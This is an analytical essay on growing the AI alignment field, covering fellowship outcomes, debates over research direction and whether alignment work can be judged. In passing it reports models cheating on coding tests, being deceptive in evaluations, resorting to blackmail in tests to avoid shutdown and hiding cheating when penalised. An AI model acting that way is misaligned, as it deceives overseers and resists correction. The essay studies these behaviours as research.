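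A fellowship covers only a small part of this. MATS has offered a 12-week research phase, after which about three quarters of fellows continue for another six to 12 months. MATS found that mentors were less involved in the extension and expected more independence from fellows, which is closer to how a research lead works. Mentors get practice as well. MATS reported that their mentoring ability improved by an average of 18 per cent during the winter 2023–24 programme, though such a figure can only be a rough judgement.

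Because the programme is short, MATS relies more on selecting people than on training them. It looks for applicants who are already nearly able to lead research, and Kidd says it favours those it can get to that point fastest over those it would improve the most. An alumnus who becomes a research lead may therefore have been likely to become one without the programme.

It is difficult to predict from an application how well someone will do. MATS found that the information in applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to the ratings.

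People also disagree about whether fellows have become better or worse. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* said that the median fellow had declined over several cohorts and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied, citing mentor ratings and coding scores, that technical ability had risen consistently. MATS's later analysis does not strongly support either view. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, and they mostly reflect a mentor's overall impression, so they would not reveal a decline in one particular skill. Kidd accepted that the share of fellows with a strong connector's disposition seemed to have fallen, but he thought their number had generally grown with the programme.

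How fast the shortage could ease depends on how often juniors become leads. Suppose each lead supervises five juniors. If one junior in ten becomes a lead every year, the number of leads grows by 50 per cent a year, and 100 leads become about 760 in five years. If only one in 50 does, 100 leads become about 160 in the same time. Hiring juniors is a good way to get more leads at the faster rate, but at the slower rate the juniors mostly add to the work of existing leads.

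The alumni data don't include this rate. MATS surveyed its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, probably from the more successful and engaged ones. An analysis of 106 of those replies covers employers, funding and publications, but not whether anybody leads a team. The employment figures are also hard to interpret, because 94 per cent of respondents in the most recent cohort are listed at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at leading AI companies. The categories must overlap or contain errors.

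When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents said it had improved their research or technical skills, the most common answer. Thirty named a stronger CV, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. These last three benefits help capable people get jobs in a field where employers rely on recommendations from people they trust, but they don't make those people better at leading research.

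The best evidence that MATS has produced leads is the organisations its alumni have started. MATS counts 446 fellows over four years and says that about 10 per cent, or roughly 45 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups. They include founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Timaeus, a research group. In an earlier MATS survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo would not exist without the programme. Kidd adds that the very best alumni now run teams at AI companies or have returned as MATS mentors. Some fellows have therefore become leads within a few years, but founding a company is a different job from leading research, and several of the 45 may have founded the same company.

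Until recently, MATS trained founders only as a by-product of training researchers. It has now added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, in a programme scheduled to run from 28 September to 4 December 2026.

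## Would new researchers work on the wrong problems?

More researchers, and more people able to lead them, will help only if enough of them work on problems that matter. Wentworth thinks they don't, and compares them to a drunk searching under a streetlight because that is where he can see. The comparison alone doesn't show that he is right, because most researchers have some reason for thinking that their problems matter. But *The Field of AI Alignment* also explains how capable and well-meaning people could drift towards easy problems without anyone deciding that they should.

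### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two new computer science graduates who join MATS or get a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She realises, correctly, that she has made no headway, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

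In Wentworth's view, Bob has made no progress on anything that might decide whether humanity survives. Such progress is very hard to measure, but anyone can see that Bob has produced something. Alice might instead have stayed until she burned out, or until her funders noticed that she had nothing to show them. Either way, the field loses Alice, who was working on the hard problem, and keeps Bob, who wasn't. Wentworth doesn't discuss what Bob does next, but people who stay in a field often go on to train newcomers and advise funders, which would move the field further from the hard problem.

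A hypothetical example shows what this implies for recruitment. Suppose 100 people join, and half start on a hard problem and half on an easy one. After a year, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second remain, which leaves five people on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. If the next 100 recruits choose problems in the same proportions as the people who remain, about 11 start on the hard problem and only about one of them stays.

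Recruiting 200 people in the first year would still have left ten working on the hard problem instead of five. Selection of this kind makes recruitment wasteful, but recruitment would be useless only if none of the newcomers could make progress on the hard problem however long they stayed. Wentworth needs a separate argument for that claim.

He also accepts that the same selection would happen if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes that the easy problems are mostly the wrong ones and links to other posts for the arguments, since answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. So the story of Alice and Bob explains how the field could have ended up working on the wrong problems, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

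Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while another's can be read, with some effort, as allowing it. The executive adopts the second theory, and the company ends up with a version even more permissive of racing than the adviser's own. If this happens, the people the company hires for safety work will work on a problem that it suited the company to choose.

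Selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers also turn away from hard problems on their own. Wentworth's third character, Carol, is studying latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its supervisors rely on. Tampering would hide the system's failures, so the supervisors could no longer find and fix them by trial and error. Carol wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, can't see where to begin, and goes back to something easier.

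She may then justify her work by adopting an assumption that removes the difficulty, or by telling herself that partial progress is useful. She may also say that the work is meant for near-term AI systems, which will solve the harder problems later. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as valuable.

This part of the argument is hard to test because scientists often solve a simplified version of a problem first, and Wentworth gives no way to tell a researcher who simplified for good reasons from one who flinched from the hard part. One reader doubted that flinching is common, arguing that people who point out new difficulties in alignment usually win approval.

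### A remedy that needs rare people

Wentworth thinks researchers avoid the hard problems because of how the field recruits. He says most newcomers in recent years have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks lack the skill to see how to approach the hardest problems.

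He would instead recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see where to start. He says, for example, that many people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, were making progress on these problems. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also keep the physicists mostly apart from the existing field, so that they would reward one another for progress on the hard problems.

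Wentworth is arguing that talent is scarce. Like those who want to recruit more people, he thinks the field lacks researchers, but he wants a different kind, and far fewer people would qualify. He thinks the field understands too little because it has too few people who could improve its understanding.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker than for the diagnosis. People can see where to start on a problem without solving any of it, and Bob also felt that he was making progress. The essay cites no results from the physicists that would distinguish them from him.

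Other people who take the hard problems seriously disagree about the skills required. One thought the work needs an ability to form new concepts and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before arriving at special relativity. Wentworth replied that he values physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, which lets them borrow tools from problems that look similar. He added that people could in principle teach themselves most of this if they stayed motivated. That makes the supply of suitable people less fixed than the essay implies.

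It also makes it hard for funders to choose whom to support, as another reader pointed out, because good work may show no visible results for years. A doctoral student in physics wanted to help and would accept low pay, but had no research ideas yet. The only route the student could see was MATS, which seemed likely to lead back to problems chosen because they are easy to work on. So at least some of the people Wentworth wants are willing to join the field but have no obvious way to do it.

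### A field without agreed problems

Wentworth had hoped that alignment would stop being "pre-paradigmatic" and then advance much faster. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is a set of shared assumptions about which theories to use, which problems deserve attention and what counts as a solution. Scientists who share one can do what he called normal science, solving puzzles within a framework they don't question. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools compete, and researchers gather facts without agreeing on which ones matter.

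Computational complexity, the study of how much work a computer must do to solve a problem, has a paradigm. A trained reader of a new paper can usually recognise the type of result, such as a proof that no method can be faster than a certain limit, and knows how it fits into the field. Everyone educated in complexity theory learns much of what a junior alignment researcher needs from a supervisor to direct their work.

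Alignment work is hard to divide up because the field lacks a paradigm. To split a project among 20 people, a manager needs parts that can be finished separately and then fitted together. That requires agreement about what the finished whole should look like, which the genome project's centres had. Twenty people told only to work on alignment might answer 20 different questions, and somebody would still have to decide which answers belonged together.

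New researchers could still be useful if they try independent approaches. If each of 20 independent approaches has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 40 approaches it is 87 per cent. Kidd's proposal to pursue many lines of research at once relies on this logic. But if all the approaches depend on the same assumption about what the problem is, they will all fail if it is mistaken, and the chance that any succeeds stays close to 5 per cent however many there are. Wentworth's selection argument is a reason to fear that the approaches are less independent than they look.

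One participant in *Conversation about paradigms* said that most people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic don't seem to have read Kuhn or to share a precise idea of what they mean by the term. The participant no longer thought the field should aim to acquire a paradigm, and instead wanted it to be able to create one, face a crisis and build another.

Wentworth believes that alignment has already partly formed a paradigm around the wrong problems. Researchers who agree on what to work on can divide the work very efficiently, even if they have chosen the wrong problems. The rapid growth in safety papers is equally compatible with this and with a healthy field that has begun to find its methods.

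### Why MIRI turned to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on alignment before almost anyone else, followed a path much like Alice's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the theory of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. In 2017 it began new projects that involved more engineering.

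By December 2020 Soares, now MIRI's president, had judged that this last effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI cut back its alignment research, spent two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 moved its main effort to policy and public communication. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explains the decision in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He holds a view close to Wentworth's, that most researchers work on topics that don't address the core difficulties, or begin by assuming those difficulties away.

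MIRI's second reason was that politicians and the public had taken the danger of extinction more seriously than it expected, and the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement calling that danger a global priority. Better prospects in politics could have justified some of the change even if the research had been going no worse than before, so MIRI's decision is weaker evidence about alignment than it first appears. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than any other plan.

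In a statement to the US Senate, Bourgon said that alignment was probably solvable in principle but might take several generations of research. On this view, time is the scarcest input, which is why MIRI wants governments to stop the development of more capable AI. MIRI (2024) likewise wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

Soares and Yudkowsky go further. They believe people shouldn't try to align smarter-than-human AI at humanity's current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. This is the most extreme form of the claim that talent is scarce, because in their view nobody alive has enough of it.

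Bourgon's post includes a colleague's dissent from MIRI's new strategy. The colleague thought research would remain MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work, especially work that would help regulators set safety standards.

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported said that many people took MIRI's retreat to mean that all work of that kind was doomed. That belief might have discouraged some of the people Wentworth now hopes to recruit. The researcher also thought that MIRI had made real contributions but had been too closed to outside ideas and badly organised. If so, its failure may be due as much to the institution as to the difficulty of the problem.

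MIRI has since moved further from technical research. MIRI (2025) described a communications team, a governance team and "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that covers most of its governance work. It was looking for spokespeople, writers and people with policy experience, so even the organisation most pessimistic about alignment research says it needs more staff.

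The governance team's main proposal is a treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. Soares has also called for an end to training general-purpose AI systems, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He wants researchers to build narrower systems instead, for purposes such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

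### What simple fixes achieved in 2025

The best evidence that work on present models isn't wasted comes from Anthropic, which kept doing it. In early 2025, Leike wrote about his worries in an internal memo. Developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, and the resulting models behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and most models of the time would resort to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. Some theories of misalignment predict this behavior, because a model that learns to pursue goals over many steps may learn to deceive people who stand in its way.

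*Alignment is not solved* says that the memo did not age well, and gives automated auditing as the main evidence. Automated auditing uses three AI models. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as one where the model under test is a shopping assistant on the dark web, or one where it will soon be shut down unless it harms people. The agent then tries to draw the model into misbehaving, and a judge model rates the transcript.

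By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude models released in May. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

Anthropic used simple methods to stop models from taking harmful actions when they worked as agents. It added examples of good behaviour, new reinforcement-learning tasks and synthetic data for the system that assigns rewards. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, this misbehaviour fell to almost nothing in the company's tests. Leike credits one colleague, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work. This is a strong example of the value of labour, since one capable person with a clear target largely removed a failure that had worried the whole field.

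Leike calls the measure "very imperfect". Anthropic used it both to guide training and to assess the result, which can make a score rise faster than the quality it is meant to measure. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Opus 4.5, then found and removed a set of training data that had encouraged it. The final model was less aware of being tested and also less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He adds that other tests and users' impressions also suggest improvement, though he can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

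Wentworth could accept all of this and still deny that improving current models brings researchers closer to aligning systems much smarter than people. Leike leaves room for that view by conceding that researchers are working "on easy mode", because they can still read and understand what their models produce. They rely on this when they write training data, check transcripts and decide whether a change has helped. Once models act in ways people can't follow, many of these methods will no longer work in the same way. Leike calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved. His team's work on hard fuzzy tasks, which made little progress in 2025, was an attempt to prepare for it.

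His answer is that people need only align an AI system good enough to take over the research. Wentworth lists this among the excuses he attributes to Carol, but examining her motives can't settle whether it is true.

### Replies to the streetlight charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the general case for experiments in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He wrote that almost all progress in deep learning has come from trying things, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He was therefore sceptical of Paul Christiano's attempt to solve alignment with mathematical proofs. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped make ChatGPT possible.

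Another researcher replied to Wentworth with an analogy from the same history. For years, many specialists in language said that neural networks only matched surface patterns and had made no progress on real understanding. They were partly right about the patterns, but the networks kept improving, and no rival approach did better. Work that advances a hard problem doesn't always seem to address its central difficulty. The researcher added that most papers at the big machine-learning conferences contribute nothing to more general AI, yet the field moves alarmingly fast.

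Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he objected that in alignment the most popular work is poor too, so it attracts newcomers. The researcher answered that popularity had been a bad guide in AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and few people noticed the first paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers make them bigger. A field can therefore succeed while most of its members admire the wrong things, as long as a few people pursue the right ones and have the means to continue.

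Wentworth then agreed that interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. That is a large exception to his verdict, since interpretability is a popular subject. His complaint about interpretability is close to MIRI's, that the direction may be sound but there isn't enough time.

He was much harsher about model organisms, scalable oversight and two other areas. He called them basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, even for preparing to hand the research over to AI systems. A reader asked how this could be true of scalable oversight, since anyone who delegates research needs a way to supervise it. Others complained that critics like Wentworth repeat their general objection without engaging with particular papers. One said that researchers are often willing to discuss how their work might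 fail, and even to change direction, when someone explains the problem in terms of that work. If that is common, talking to researchers could redirect some of the misdirected work, at far less cost than recruiting physicists.

Another reader objected to the example of Alice. The known arguments against work on latent knowledge and debate show that it may fail in the worst case, but they don't rule out that some combination of methods could succeed. Someone who leaves after a few months may have given up at the first serious obstacle. On this view, Alice was wrong to think she could do nothing, so her departure is a loss to the field.

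Theoretical work offers few checks against reality, and people reason badly over long chains of abstract argument when nothing corrects them. A researcher who avoids working on problems just because they are easy to study may still produce good mathematics that never applies to any real AI system. Moving people from experiments to theory would therefore waste their effort in a different way, unless someone found a better way to tell when the theory was going wrong.

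### Will the work carry over?

Both sides agree that present models are easier to align than much more capable ones will be. They disagree about whether work on present models will still be useful for the more capable ones. Wentworth judges research by whether it would remain relevant after everything else needed for a solution had changed. Leike expects change to come in small steps, so researchers can adapt their safeguards from each model to the next and never face the whole difficulty at once.

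Gradual progress has already changed some minds. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Hubinger values model organisms because they let researchers test their methods repeatedly.

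But both Hubinger and Greenblatt expect trouble once models are clearly superhuman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained that reaching that point could matter even if capabilities rise smoothly, because a system more powerful than people can take many more actions, including ones that hide what it does. A method could therefore work on ten successive models and fail on the eleventh.

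Events since Leike's essay give some grounds for concern. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures, Christiano (2026) argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, although the agents did not aim to seize full control and didn't see people as obstacles. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had done well on Leike's measure only months earlier. A company can therefore achieve a good score with one model and still have a serious failure with its later systems. The measure may still be sound, because the agents in the attack were not the model that Leike's team had assessed.

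Christiano describes the available fixes as "promising but partial", and his work reflects that. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees the company's practices. His main job is to lead the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical approach in case today's methods fail completely. If he is right to prepare for both outcomes, newcomers could be useful in either kind of work, and funders would choose between them based on which was more neglected.

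Researchers can test part of the disagreement by checking whether a method that worked on one model also works, unchanged, on a more capable one. Anthropic's results from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 are a small test of this kind, and they support Leike's view. But every such test so far has used models whose behaviour people could still read and judge. Leike compares working beyond that point to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

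## Can good alignment research be told from bad?

Leike's worry about working towards a score nobody fully trusts applies to research as well as AI systems. Funders and managers can make up for a lack of research taste by paying for many attempts, but only if they can tell which results are good.

### What a reviewer's mistakes cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of research proposals are sound, and that a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer accepts 40 of the 50 sound ones and 190 of the 950 unsound ones. The reviewer is right about four proposals in five, yet only 17 per cent of the accepted proposals are sound. The table changes one assumption at a time.

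| Change | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Twice as many proposals | 80 | 380 | 17% |
| 10% of proposals are sound | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| A second, independent reviewer must also accept | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| The reviewer accepts only 2% of unsound proposals | 40 | 19 | 68% |

Doubling the proposals brings in 40 more sound ones, but the share that are sound stays the same. Whether this is progress depends on how the accepted proposals are used. If each one leads to an experiment that shows whether the idea works, the unsound ones waste some money and the extra 40 are a gain. If a company relies on accepted work to decide that an AI system is safe to release, the unsound proposals could do far more harm than the sound ones do good.

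Better researchers could also raise the share, but they would have to be much better. To reach 68 per cent with the original reviewer, about 34 per cent of proposals would have to be sound, nearly seven times as many as at the start. Adding a second reviewer is easier, provided that the two don't miss the same flaws.

### The client who wanted seven lines

Wentworth (2023) thinks that the people who would judge alignment work understand too little to do it well. To illustrate this, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this. On a flat sheet, at most two lines can all be perpendicular to one another. The client still concludes that it is possible in principle.

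Wentworth expects this to happen by default when people ask others to do thinking that they couldn't do themselves. A kind expert may ignore an incoherent request and do something sensible, while a cynical one may deliver something that looks right and hide its problems. The client might also hire a confident fraud, because it takes some expertise to recognize a real expert. Worst of all, clients who don't notice a failure can't learn from it, so trying again won't help.

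In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Wentworth guesses that at least 30 per cent of the people who want AI to solve alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler. The example fits the models that existed when he wrote it better than current ones, which developers train to answer questions, but a boss can still check for one kind of failure and overlook another.

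Better tools would help a little. Wentworth describes an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one beside it. Someone solved the problem by putting a small rubber wheel on the lever. That fix worked because the designers knew which mistake to prevent. In alignment, he argues, the people designing such tools would need the same understanding that their users lack.

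He therefore advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to learn more about aligning systems much smarter than people. Even partial understanding helps, since a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to question the model's answer. On this view, extra labour is valuable mainly when it improves the judgement of the people who direct it.

### Is checking easier than doing?

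Leike bases his plan for automated alignment research on the opposite expectation, that people can often judge work they would struggle to produce. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that computers can quickly check solutions to many problems they can't quickly solve. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. Leike later told 80,000 Hours that AI could make judging work easier still, because confirming a bug that an AI assistant has pointed out is easier than finding every bug in a program.

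Leike also gives exceptions to the principle. It is easier to write your own signature than to decide whether a signature is genuine. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements at home, and many supplements lack the ingredients or benefits their makers claim. Wentworth would predict a market like this when clients know too little. Leike accepts that his supporting examples don't prove the principle holds for alignment research, though he thinks they strongly suggest it.

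Critics of Wentworth's essay similarly objected that people successfully pay others to think all the time, and that the head of Apple could not personally design an iPhone. Wentworth replied that these arrangements usually work either because the client could have done the job, or because the product is standardised and other experts can tell when someone is doing the work badly. Doctors can judge other doctors in this way, even though placebos easily fool patients.

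Wentworth's own example was his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app is a mess. A critic pointed out that people can see an app is slow and buggy without knowing how to program, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't tell which developer would do better, and couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found out. So even when failures are easy to see, buying many attempts only works if each one is cheap.

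Another participant compared President Kennedy with King Louis XV. Kennedy could have offered a prize for a moon landing without understanding rockets, because anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and returned. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine in the same way, because his contemporaries had no standard method for testing whether a treatment worked. In this comparison, the buyer needs to be able to check the expert's result but doesn't need to understand how the expert achieved it.

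People also rely on what they know about whoever did the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an employer whose checks would catch an honest mistake in a program but not a flaw the programmer had deliberately hidden. Those checks are good enough if the employer has reason to think the programmer is honest. There is usually evidence of that kind for human researchers, but it is harder to get for an AI system. Leike has a similar reservation, because someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who didn't know about the trick would miss it.

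Leike's best argument is that a field whose members couldn't judge alignment research would be in trouble even without AI agents, because a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else and every developer would have to find a solution alone. Wentworth replied to a similar point in the discussion that people's ability to judge isn't fixed. A field that can't yet recognise a solution may learn to, which is why he wants people to improve their understanding first.

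A later review of Wentworth's essay took a position between the two. The reviewer thought that ideas are generally easier to understand than to invent, so a developer that moved slowly and examined every proposal might benefit from delegating alignment research to AI. But a reckless developer could ask its AI about alignment and then carry out an overconfident plan.

### Which alignment work can people check?

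Alignment includes work like the moon landing and work like the seven lines. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, researchers try to improve a number. The second is like ordinary science, where they interpret experiments and test their interpretations with new experiments. In the third, which he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof will give them the answer by the time they need it.

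Leike thinks several areas of alignment already have a usable metric. *Alignment is not solved* lists performance gap recovered for weak supervision, automated auditing for the behaviour of released models, and automated attacks for control (preventing harm from AI systems that may be misaligned). Anthropic has also scored training methods by how much they close the gap to perfect performance on safety benchmarks. A funder can pay for many attempts at these tasks and use the score to pick the best, as long as a higher score still means a better result.

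Experimental work is harder to judge, but Carlsmith thinks it compares well with biology or physics. He cites, for example, the finding that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations by training the models further. They can also examine and alter a model far more easily than a neuroscientist can examine a brain, and many experiments are quick. Yudkowsky is generally pessimistic about judging alignment research, but he makes an exception for interpretability because people can see whether its results are good.

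Wentworth's client seems most realistic in conceptual work, which includes identifying new ways AI could go wrong, comparing overall strategies, and arguing that a system is safe before anyone has seen it in the situation that matters. Carlsmith notes that people have a weak record of reaching agreement in comparable subjects, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future. Work doesn't belong in this group just because it takes hard thinking. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check it against observations.

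A reader can check the proof of a theorem about idealised agents, but the proof doesn't show that the theorem's definition of an agent fits the AI systems that companies will build. Wentworth's warning about ignorant clients therefore also applies to funders of the theoretical work he wants more of.

Some conceptual questions become testable over time. Researchers first discussed deceptive AI systems in theory and can now test some of those ideas on real models. Carlsmith expects experiments to improve the evaluation of conceptual work too. For instance, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. He is cautiously optimistic that current kinds of experimental work would be enough to build an AI system as good at alignment research as the best people, and that this system could then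 help with the remaining research.

How far this optimism is justified depends on how much of the field's work falls into each group, and nobody in this debate gives a figure. Leike (2026), the main defender of the view that evaluation is the easier task, conceded on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. His view could still be right, since judging a paper with taste may be much easier than writing it, but scores alone won't be enough to tell good work from bad in most of the field.

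### When experts can trust their judgement

If scores can't separate good research from bad, the field depends on the judgement of experienced people. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when such judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had studied experts' errors and Klein their successes, but they agreed that expert intuition is reliable when the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure of themselves when neither condition is met.

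Some judgements in alignment meet these conditions better than others. A researcher who predicts an experiment's result may know within days whether the prediction was right, and can make hundreds of such predictions in a career. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting which research will help align systems far smarter than people, because no such system exists to test it on. The taste researchers develop from experiments on current models may or may not carry over to those predictions.

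Funders can get some feedback by making forecasts about their grants and scoring those forecasts later, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) does (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). Its staff can then learn whether projects turn out as they expected, but they can't easily learn whether a successful project made AI safer.

### How far reviewers agree

When no right answer is known, people often check whether reviewers agree with one another. Leike cites the NeurIPS conference, which had separate committees review the same papers. By his account, they made the same decision 77 per cent of the time. He finds this impressive because he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review. People who compared answers from OpenAI's models agreed with each other about as often, on what was presumably an easier task.

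The 77 per cent agreement is less impressive once chance is taken into account. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that decided at random would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly because both reject most papers. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, describes the usual correction in its *Unjournal data update*. The correction gives 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If one paper in four is accepted, 77 per cent agreement becomes about 0.39, and the second committee would reject about 46 per cent of the papers that the first accepted. Acceptance by one committee is still informative, because it raises the chance of acceptance by the other from 25 to 54 per cent.

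Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The Unjournal points out that they may share a prejudice or misread a paper in the same way. Wentworth believes that alignment researchers share a preference for easy problems, which, if true, could lead a panel of them to agree on poor choices.

Leike wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagreed about whether any given piece of conceptual work was real progress. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's remark that people in effective altruism had argued for ten years about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. Both men were honest and could explain their views at length, but people still couldn't work out who was right.

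Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers whose judgement he trusted to value the same nine grants, which covered policy and training as well as technical research. The researchers first compared the grants in pairs, then compared groups of grants with a reference grant and ultimately with a year of Christiano's work. For each grant, they gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained its value relative to the others.

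Five of the six participants used both methods on all nine grants, which produced 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 of those pairs, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. One participant's ranges failed to overlap for six grants, and another's for only one. The grants were four years old and some results were already visible, so the participants had an easier task than a funder judging a new proposal. Part of the inconsistency may come from the methods, one of which a participant described as painful to use.

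After an hour of discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped, but ranges can overlap without agreeing closely. For one grant, a participant gave a range of –16 to 54 and another gave 48 to 90, which barely overlap, while a third gave 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, because the participants might have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. They had also all received the same summary of the grants, which included some of his opinions. He suggests having a separate group value the same grants independently.

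The participants did tend to think that the value was very unevenly spread. Many gave most of it to a single grant and considered several others nearly worthless. If that is typical, a funder who can pick out the best projects will achieve far more than one who can't, even with the same budget. Sempere also calculated that the equivalent of half to two full-time people could produce rough estimates for every grant in effective altruism. Since so few people could make them, the difficulty lies in knowing whether the estimates are right. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a similar uncertainty after a prize contest for essays on AI, saying that different judges could reasonably have picked other winners.

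### When more attempts make the choice worse

The earlier illustration assumed that a reviewer accepts a fixed share of unsound work. A funder who keeps only the best of many attempts faces another danger. In a discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter argued that choosing the proposals that look best to a reviewer also favours those that fool the reviewer.

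Another invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 5 per cent of proposals are sound and look good. One in 1,000 is unsound but looks even better, because it happens to exploit one of the reviewer's blind spots. The rest look poor. The reviewer picks the proposal that looks best.

| Number of proposals | Chance that the reviewer picks a sound one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 63% |
| 100 | 90% |
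| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | less than 1% |

At first, more proposals help because the pool is more likely to include a sound one. Beyond a certain number, they do harm because the pool probably also includes a flawed one that fools the reviewer. Human researchers are unlikely to offer a funder 5,000 solutions to the same problem, but AI agents could. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that reviewers will be worse at spotting errors in the agents' work than in human work.

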